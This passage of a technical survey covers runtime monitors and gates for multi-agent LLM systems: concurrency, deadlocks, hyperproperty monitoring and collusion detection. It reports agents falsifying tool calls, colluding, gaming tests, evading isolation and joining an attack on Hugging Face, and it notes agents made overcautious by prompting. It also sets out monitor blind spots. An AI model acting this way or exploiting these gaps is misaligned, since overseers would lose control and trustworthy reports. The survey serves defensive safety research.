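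The gate that was easier to override therefore did better, partly because many of the rules require certain calls, which an agent can't make once its run is over. Block-and-warn also raised the share of correct answers by about two percentage points on average. But compliance fell slightly for two models that had already followed most of the rules.

**MENTOR.** Anand and colleagues ran three other gates on the same MANTRA tasks. Averaging their success rates for single runs over the four open-weight models and four types of task gives:

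| Gate | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 45.6% |
| DynaGuard | 36.4% |
| Progent, in which a language model writes constraints on arguments | 46.4% |
| AgentSpec | 50.5% |
| MENTOR, masking tokens | 62.6% |
| MENTOR, explaining and suggesting | 65.1% |

A run succeeds only if the agent makes the required calls and avoids forbidden ones, so these figures don't give a separate violation rate. They do show that a poor gate can be worse than none. MENTOR wasn't always best; on one type of task, with the strongest open-weight model, it reached 79% and AgentSpec reached 84%. Anand and colleagues did not test Agent-C.

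Only the explaining version of MENTOR could be used with closed models. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and by 3 to 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Delay is easiest to see with the small Llama 3.1 model, where each proposed call on workplace tasks took 0.6 seconds without a gate, 0.7 with explanations, 2.3 with masking and 31 with Progent.

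**ContrAgent.** Xiao and colleagues used tasks that a written procedure either permits or forbids. A good gate lets the agent complete the former and stops the latter:

| Method, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
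| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Prompting made the agent too cautious, especially under long procedures. With one or two constraints, the agent completed 87% of the permitted tasks, but with ten or more it completed only 18%. ContrAgent completed at least 77% throughout. With the weaker Flash-Lite model, prompting stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. But ContrAgent couldn't make up for the model's lower ability, and its completion rate on permitted tasks fell to 68%.

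Xiao and colleagues also report that ContrAgent cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. This result isn't directly comparable with those for the other defences they list, because they replayed old logs for ContrAgent and took the other figures from published live runs. In a replay, an attack counts as stopped at the first refusal, but a live agent might have tried another way.

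### Two requests at the same moment

None of these tests had several agents sending requests to the gate at once. When agents do, decisions and effects no longer happen one at a time unless somebody makes sure of it. Suppose 49 machines have started in the last hour, and the TestRunner and the Security agent each request one more:

| Step | What happens | Machines started in the last hour |
|---|---|---|
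| 1 | The gate reads 49 and allows the TestRunner's request. | 49 |
| 2 | The gate reads 49 and allows the Security agent's request. | 49 |
| 3 | The TestRunner's machine starts. | 50 |
| 4 | The Security agent's machine starts. | 51 |

Both checks used a correct count, but together they allowed a violation of Rule 3. As Ferrando notes, an ordered event log doesn't prevent this. At step 2 the log is complete and in order, but it contains only 49 starts.

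Checking and releasing therefore have to be one atomic step, meaning that no other request can come in between. The usual tool is a lock, which only one request can hold at a time. The gate takes the lock for the TestRunner's request, reads 49, reserves the last place by raising the count to 50, and gives up the lock. When it handles the Security agent's request, it reads 50 and refuses.

The count now includes machines that have permission but haven't started. If a machine fails to start, the gate frees its place. A machine that does start should keep its place until an hour after its start time. Suppose 50 machines get permission at 13:00 but wait in a queue until 13:55. If their places became free at 14:00, another 50 could start immediately, and 100 machines would have started within about five minutes.

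Rule 1 has a similar gap, because a test failure can arrive after the gate checks a version but before the merge takes effect. The gate could hold a lock on that version until the merge finishes, so that the log records any failure either before the check or after the merge. Alternatively, the code repository could accept the merge only if the version's test record hasn't changed since the gate read it.

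Agent-C would need the same protection if it were used with several agents. Before each call, it looks up stored data, such as who placed an order, and assumes that no other process changes that data. With two customer-service agents, one could cancel an order just after Agent-C had checked it for the other.

### What the lock costs

How much the gate slows the agents depends on how long it holds the lock. Suppose 100 agents each make a tool call every 20 seconds, and each call takes two seconds. Together they make five calls per second. If one lock covered each call from start to finish, only one call could run at a time, so the agents could make only one call every two seconds, a tenth as many.

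A lock that covers only the check and the reservation is held for much less time. In Ferrando's measurements, a guarded call to a trivial tool took 0.3 milliseconds without monitors and 1.2 milliseconds with eight monitors that answered immediately. Even if the lock were held for the full 1.2 milliseconds, five calls per second would keep it busy only 0.6% of the time. Real monitors take time to compute, but ContrAgent's checks on SOPBench took a median of 0.1 milliseconds per call. The original problem would return if a language model spent two seconds labelling the call's text while the lock was held, so the labeller should finish before the gate takes the lock.

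Many requests don't need to wait for each other. Under Rule 1, merging version 7 doesn't affect whether version 8 may be merged, so one lock per version is enough. Ferrando accepts this kind of argument about a particular rule in place of a general lock.

### Refusals that leave agents waiting for each other

With several locks, agents can block each other. Suppose deploying code and changing the database both require a lock on the code and a lock on the database. If the Committer holds the code lock and waits for the database lock while the TestRunner does the opposite, neither can continue. This deadlock can't occur if agents always take the locks in the same order.

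Rules can cause a deadlock without any locks. Suppose an operator adds two rules:

- The Committer may not merge anything while a critical report is open.
- The Security agent may close a critical report only after the Committer has merged a fix.

Together, the rules cause a deadlock once a critical report is open, though each sounds reasonable on its own. The gate correctly blocks the merge because the report is open, and correctly blocks closing the report because there has been no merge, so the flaw stays in the code.

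A check for contradictions between rules can miss this. ContrAgent tests whether all its contracts can hold together, and these two can, for example in a run with no critical reports. The operator also has to check whether the agents can still finish their work from every situation they might reach, which is harder. MENTOR's game checks a property of this kind for one agent and its environment. For a group, the game would also have to include the other agents' actions.

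A simpler safeguard works while the agents run. Each time the gate refuses an action, it records which other action would lift the refusal and which agent could take it. If the records show agents waiting for each other in a circle, the gate can alert a person. In the example, the Committer and the Security agent are waiting for each other, and the fix is to exempt merges that repair the reported flaw.

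### Tasks on remote systems

A gate can hold the message that delegates a task to a remote agent, but it can't block what that agent then does. If an outside vendor's TestRunner reports that it has started 20 machines, the gate can send a cancellation, but the machines are already running.

The gate therefore has to treat the delegation as the risky action. For Rule 3, it could reserve 20 places before sending the task and rely on the vendor to keep to that number. It is safer if the vendor's agent can start machines only by requesting each one through the gate. Code changes are easier to control because the remote agent can return a proposed version that only the local Committer can merge, so Rule 1 applies as usual.

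### When the monitor fails

A monitor can crash, lose events or return a verdict too late, so the operator has to decide beforehand what happens to the waiting action. A fail-open gate lets the action run, and a fail-closed gate blocks it. Ferrando's guarantee requires a fail-closed gate. If the gate is fail-open, anyone who can overload the monitor can disable the rule.

Failing closed has drawbacks too. If one central gate controls all tool calls, its failure stops every agent at once. Some actions also reduce risk, such as shutting down a machine or reverting a broken merge, and refusing them could do more harm than letting them run unchecked. It makes sense to choose between failing open and failing closed for each type of action, so that shutdowns and reverts go through even when merges and requests for new machines have to wait.

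The gate also has to detect when monitoring fails. AgenticRV gives each monitor a deadline, and a verdict that arrives after a decision can't change that decision. If a monitor doesn't receive some events, AgenticRV marks it as out of sync instead of silently relying on its old state.

A refusal that stops an agent partway through a procedure can also leave a system in an inconsistent state, as *AgentLTL* warns. Suppose the Committer changes the format of a database and then wants to deploy the code that uses the new format. If the gate fails between the two steps and refuses the deployment, the old code keeps running on a database it can't read. The gate should check both steps before allowing the first, and always let the Committer restore the old format.

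## What a monitor of single traces cannot check

Better engineering can reduce most of the errors described so far. But a monitor can't check some rules from a single trace, even if the log is complete, correctly ordered and correctly labelled. Other rules depend on events that nobody recorded.

### Rules that compare executions

Suppose the code-review deployment buys its test machines by auction. Agents A and B, which belong to two vendors, each submit a sealed bid, and the lower bid wins. One rule says that A's bid must not depend on B's private costs. Consider two runs:

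| | A's costs | B's private costs | A's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 80 | 95 | 90 |
| Run 2 | 80 | 120 | 100 |

An agent that always bids 90 when its costs are 80 could have produced run 1, and an agent that always bids 100 could have produced run 2. Both agents would obey the rule, so neither run shows a violation by itself. The two runs together do show one if A doesn't bid at random and nothing else it may use differs between them.

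This rule is a hyperproperty. An ordinary rule corresponds to a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty corresponds to a set of permitted sets of traces. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term in 2008, according to Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems*. HyperLTL, a logic for such rules, extends LTL with the phrases "for every trace" and "there is a trace". The bidding rule reads:

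for every two traces t and t′: if A's permitted inputs are the same in t and t′, then A's bids are the same

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that for rules of this kind, a monitor that judges each trace separately and never raises a false alarm detects no violations. A system that could only produce the trace t would obey the rule, because t always agrees with itself, so flagging t would be a false alarm. This is true of every trace, so the monitor can't flag any. The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its verdict, so a more capable language model would have the same limit.

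The main example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, so neither run appears to break the rule on its own.

Nine language models each judged ten versions of this leak three times. When they judged one action at a time, eight models never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked 3 of 30 leaking trials and 1 of 30 harmless ones. When the same models received both runs, eight flagged all 30 leaks and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. The reported pairs all contained a leak, so these figures don't measure how often the models would flag a harmless pair.

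The theorem doesn't cover every rule that action-by-action checks miss. In another test, an agent gave away calendar details a little at a time until the total exceeded what the user had agreed to. It did so in 22 of 60 runs without a suitable guard and in none with a guard that kept a running total. Like Rule 3, a limit on total disclosure can be checked by remembering earlier actions, without a second execution.

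Pandey and colleagues also looked for the scheduling leak in 80 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none. Their first analysis had reported a significant leak, but only because it counted a difference in wording between the two conditions; the offered slots were identical. Whoever writes a comparison rule therefore has to decide both which information the agent may use and which differences in its output matter.

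### How much one trace can reveal

If a monitor may make some errors, a single trace can still be useful. An assistant that answers a request for a delivery address with "O+" has clearly used the wrong data. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures how far this can go. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of traces from clean runs and P₁ that of traces from leaking runs. Their total variation distance, TV, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of clean runs approved and the share of leaking runs blocked. For any monitor that reads one trace:

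balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

To see why, suppose the monitor approves exactly the traces in a set S. Its balanced accuracy is ½[P₀(S) + 1 − P₁(S)] = ½ + ½[P₀(S) − P₁(S)]. By definition, TV is the largest value of P₀(S) − P₁(S) over all sets S, so balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½TV. If TV is 0.2, for example, no monitor can exceed 60%.

Xu tested nine models on an assistant that served several customers and sometimes gave one customer's data to another. When TV was 0, all nine performed at chance, as the bound requires of any model. When TV was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind for the requested field raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%, so much of the shortfall came from unclear instructions. The models were several generations old, and newer ones may do better when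 TV is 1.

A further test gave the models different information about what the assistant should have answered, with or without an explicit rule for comparing:

| Information | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One trace only | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run with other customers' data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's correct stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

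In the first row, a model was given the comparison rule and had to imagine the second run. The value it imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, and most mismatches occurred because it repeated the value it had already read. Asking a judge to imagine another run therefore cannot replace running the system again.

### Finding a second run to compare

A monitor for hyperproperties stores earlier traces and compares new ones with them. For the bidding rule, it can store just one bid for each combination of A's permitted inputs and look it up when the same inputs recur. Other rules require more computation. The general algorithm in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) may have to try every combination of traces. A thousand traces form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

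The monitor also has to align the traces. Beutner and Finkbeiner note that most logics for hyperproperties move through all traces in lockstep. This doesn't suit language-model agents, because one run may contain an extra tool call that shifts every later step. For the auction, comparing the bids themselves is better than comparing the tenth event of each run.

A larger problem is that ordinary operation rarely produces two runs with the same permitted inputs. Chalupa and colleagues simulated a robot that might reveal a secret destination through its movements. A monitor that could request comparison runs with the same public inputs typically found the leak after observing one or two traces. A monitor that waited for matching traces often needed hundreds, and with the longest inputs it found no leak in 2,048 traces. Deliberately replaying a few runs can therefore expose a leak that a large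 archive of traces would miss.

A monitor can't reach a verdict on some hyperproperties from observed traces alone. Suppose outsiders must not be able to infer from the agents' public messages that the code has a critical flaw. Then for every run with a flaw, there must be a run without one that produces the same messages. The monitor can't confirm a violation, because a missing match may still occur later, and it can't confirm compliance, because the next flawed run may have no match. Chalupa and colleagues solve this for ordinary programs by giving the monitor a trusted way to construct the possible runs. This is harder with language models, because no sample of their outputs is guaranteed to include everything they could do.

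Random variation is another difficulty, because a language model may bid 90 once and 100 the next time even if it has never received B's costs. The monitor then has to compare how often each bid occurs. Xu shows that detecting a leak that changes the probability of a bid by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² replays per condition. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 replays for a change of 10 percentage points and 10,000 for a change of one point.

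Comparing more of the output also raises more false alarms. Xu tested two instructions on responses that could leak in the requested field or in a passing remark:

| What the monitor compared | Leaks detected in the requested field | Leaks detected elsewhere | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested field only | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The whole response | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

If the monitor reruns only agent A and feeds it the messages the other agents sent the first time, the replay can't show how those agents would have reacted to a different bid. Rerunning all the agents does show this, but it takes far more computation and adds the random variation of every agent. Either way, the replay needs an isolated copy of the auction so that it doesn't submit real bids, and an agent that recognises the copy may behave differently there.

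### Tracking or withholding the data

Data-flow tracking avoids the second run. The system labels B's costs as private, passes the label on to every value computed from them, and blocks a bid that carries the label. This catches a bid copied or calculated from B's costs, but misses the case where A reads the costs and then chooses between 90 and 100, because neither number carries the label.

A stricter version treats everything an agent does after reading private data as affected by it:

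always, for every agent a: bid(a) → not (true since read_rival_costs(a))

This is an ordinary past-time rule, so a monitor can check it on one trace. If the log records every way the costs can reach an agent, the monitor catches every leak. But it also blocks agents that read the costs and would have made the same bid without them. Pandey and colleagues examined the published designs of six guards for agents, without running them, and found that none compared executions. The two strongest designs covered all of the eight kinds of violation except this one, though one of the two designs raised extra false alarms.

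The simplest solution is usually to keep B's costs from the model that chooses A's bid. The bid then can't depend on them, so no monitor has to prove that it doesn't. This works if the agent doesn't need the private data for the same task. If it does, the choice is between accepting false alarms and running replays. More detailed logs would make tracking more accurate, but they can't show what the agent would have bid with other data.

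### What an agent knew

Suppose the Committer merges version 7 after its tests have failed. An investigator may want to know whether the Committer knew about the failure. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, gives this question an exact meaning, which *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) states as a comparison of traces:

agent i knows p on trace t if p holds on every possible trace that i can't distinguish from t

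If the failure report reached the Committer and reports are never forged, every trace with the same report contains the failure, so the Committer knows about it in this sense. If no report arrived, there may be an otherwise identical trace in which the tests never failed. A monitor can't determine from the log alone which traces are possible. It also needs a model of the system that specifies, for example, which messages can get lost.

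Some rules concern what agents know about each other. Something is common knowledge if every agent knows it, every agent knows that every agent knows it, and so on without end. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2023) explains that HyperLTL can't express this because HyperLTL can refer to individual traces but not to sets of them. In *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024), Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues built a monitor for a logic that can express common knowledge. The monitor starts with one trace, adds every observed trace that some agent can't distinguish from it, and repeats this for each added trace. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds on all of these traces.

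In one example, a message arrives either at once or one step late, and the sender can't tell which. If it arrives at once, the sender can't rule out a run in which it was delayed. In that delayed run, the receiver can't rule out that the sender sent it one step later. Repeating this reasoning leads to a run in which the message hasn't arrived by the end, so its arrival is not common knowledge in the original run, even though it did arrive.

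The monitor can report that common knowledge is missing as soon as it finds a counterexample, but it can never confirm common knowledge, because a later trace may provide one. The search also takes longer with more and longer traces, rising from 0.5 seconds for 35 traces of 20 steps to 231 seconds for 155 traces of 80 steps.

An agent can also know something in the formal sense without its language model using it. For example, the model may overlook a failure report among thousands of other lines of input. A log of each model call's input shows what the agent could have known. To find out whether the report influenced the merge, an investigator could rerun the call several times with and without the report, which again means comparing executions.

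### What an agent intended or could have prevented

When a coding agent's program passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, the agent may have deliberately exploited the tests or tried to solve the task and failed. *SpecBench*, a benchmark for coding agents, counts the entire gap between visible and hidden results as cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) criticises this because SpecBench's own analysis found that deliberate exploits were rare and honest mistakes explained most of the gap.

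*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) treats the language model as an opaque component and limits the monitor to checking observable behaviour. A model's written reasoning, where available, can contain evidence of intention that the tool log lacks, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that it is incomplete and may be untruthful. That work also warns against rerunning an agent until a reasoning monitor stops raising alarms, because this selects for reasoning that the monitor fails to flag. Changing the incentive is more informative. If an agent stops altering tests when its score no longer depends on them, the score probably motivated the alterations.

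A monitor of single traces also can't check whether an agent could have done something it didn't do. Suppose the Security agent did nothing while the Committer merged a vulnerable version. The trace could be the same whether or not the Security agent had a tool for stopping merges, so the trace alone may not show whether the agent could have prevented the merge.

Strategic logics can express claims about what agents could have achieved. Alternating-time temporal logic, for example, has an operator for "this group of agents has a strategy that guarantees p, whatever the others do". Evaluating it requires a model of everything each agent could have done, including the actions nobody took. The strategy also has to work with the information the agents had, since a veto is useless to an agent that doesn't know about the flaw. A monitor can check the simplest cases if the log records which tools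 were available at each step. It could then check the rule "if a critical flaw was visible to the Security agent and a veto was available, it used the veto". For longer plans, a model checker is more suitable than a monitor.

### Collusion as a test case

Collusion between the two bidders involves all of these questions. Some forms of it are easy to prohibit with an ordinary rule:

always, for every two agents a and b and every auction x: tells_bid(a, b, x) → (true since closed(x))

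No bidder may tell another its bid before the auction has closed. A spatial rule can go further and forbid any channel between bidders. What a monitor can detect depends on how the bidders coordinate:

| How the bidders coordinate | What the trace contains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A sends B its planned bid. | the forbidden message | nothing, if the log and labels are right |
| They use an innocent-looking phrase as a signal. | the message, without its agreed meaning | whether the phrase is a signal |
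| Both follow the same pricing service. | two requests and two similar bids | whether the service coordinates them or merely gives good advice |
| Each keeps its bids high because it expects the other to do so. | a series of high bids | whether they are coordinating at all |

The last case is tacit coordination, which needs no private exchange. Suppose both agents have costs of 80 and bid 100 in twenty auctions in a row, with public results after each. The trace is the same whether each agent concluded that undercutting the other would start a price war, or each misjudged the other's costs and considered 100 the best bid in each auction separately.

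The difference lies in how A would respond if B bid 90. An investigator can test this in an isolated copy of the auction by replacing B with a program that bids 90 once. If A bids much lower for the next few auctions and then returns to 100, it may be punishing the lower bid. If A keeps bidding 100, punishment is less likely. A temporary drop doesn't prove an agreement, because an agent that merely reacts to competition may also lower its bids for a while. Repeating the test with different costs and opponents would strengthen the evidence. Recording more ordinary auctions would help less, because the agents might never leave their usual pattern.

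An operator can also prohibit the outcome, for instance with a rule that no winning bid may exceed the bidder's costs by more than 15%. A monitor with reliable cost data can check this exactly, but the rule limits prices and doesn't test for collusion. It would flag an honest bidder that charges a high price and miss collusion that keeps prices 14% above cost. A price limit may still be what the operator needs.

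### When the harm is in the meaning

A temporal monitor relies on its labeller to interpret text, so the labelling errors discussed earlier also affect its results. Exact checks can miss many violations. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect the limits of a task, the program that checked results missed 331 of 558 runs that crossed a boundary. Searching the log for the secret value beyond the boundary would have found only 46 of those 331. A language-model judge identified the others, so the total depends partly on that judge's accuracy.

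Judges can also miss violations that a simple program would find. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge received the full conversation, every tool call and the code of the grading program, yet missed 12 of 27 safety violations. The program found the violations by matching the arguments of tool calls. When the judge also received the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

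Adding structure to messages helps wherever a field can replace free text. Where free text remains, the operator needs a better labeller. More traces are useful mainly for testing and calibrating the labeller, and a more expressive temporal logic doesn't help. Even a perfect labeller can only establish what an agent claimed, not whether the claim is true.

### Events that nobody connected: the message board of July 2026

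In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with agents it meant to keep isolated from each other. The AI evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In the period METR studied, the agents posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

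A simple rule would have flagged the board:

always, for every two different agents a and b and every item x: read(a, x) → not (true since wrote(b, x))

In an isolated test, no agent may read anything another agent has written. This is a safety property, and a monitor can check it without interpreting messages or comparing alternative executions. Like Rule 3, though, it needs a joint trace, because one agent's log records that the agent read an item but not who wrote it.

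The alarm could have come three hours after the first message on the main board, when 53 agents had already posted 1,188 messages. The attack on Hugging Face began about two days later.

To apply the rule, a monitor would have needed the identity of each agent and a record of every item that an agent wrote to or read from a place others could reach. METR was able to reconstruct most of this afterwards, but its records had gaps that also matter for a live monitor:

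| Record | What METR had | Effect on a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | the contents of the main board | It would miss exchanges in other places, which METR considers a small minority. |
| Reads and writes by each agent | about 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing | It could miss individual violations but would still find many others. |
| Times | approximate start and end times for each transcript, but none for single actions | It couldn't reliably order events without reconstructing their times. |
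| Tool calls | transcripts in which some calls were falsified | It could evaluate an action that never happened and miss the one that did. |

METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. These cases were small tests, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. Falsification is worse for a monitor than missing events because a falsified log can look complete. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* considers the extreme case in which any event may have been replaced by any other. The monitor then can't distinguish between traces of the same length, so it can conclude nothing that depends on their content. The remedy is to record calls outside the agent's control, preferably also at the service that receives them, and to compare the two records.

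The case also illustrates that actions alone don't show what an agent intended. The break-in at Hugging Face could have been an attempt to steal answers to the test, but METR concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. This conclusion is uncertain because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that sometimes made mistakes.

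METR also noticed that agents often seemed to understand messages that contained too little context for an outsider to follow. METR suggests that the agents shared context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Copies of one model may therefore need to exchange very little to collude, which would make a labeller that looks for explicit agreements less reliable. The rule above would still work, because it prohibits every exchange regardless of content.

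More traces of the same kind would not have closed the gaps, and better logging would have closed them only in places that somebody had thought to log. The operator should therefore block every connection that a test doesn't need and record the rest. Before the test, a program can also write a unique marker wherever one agent can write, then check whether another agent can read it. If it can, the agents aren't isolated, and the operator has found a channel missing from the monitor's records.
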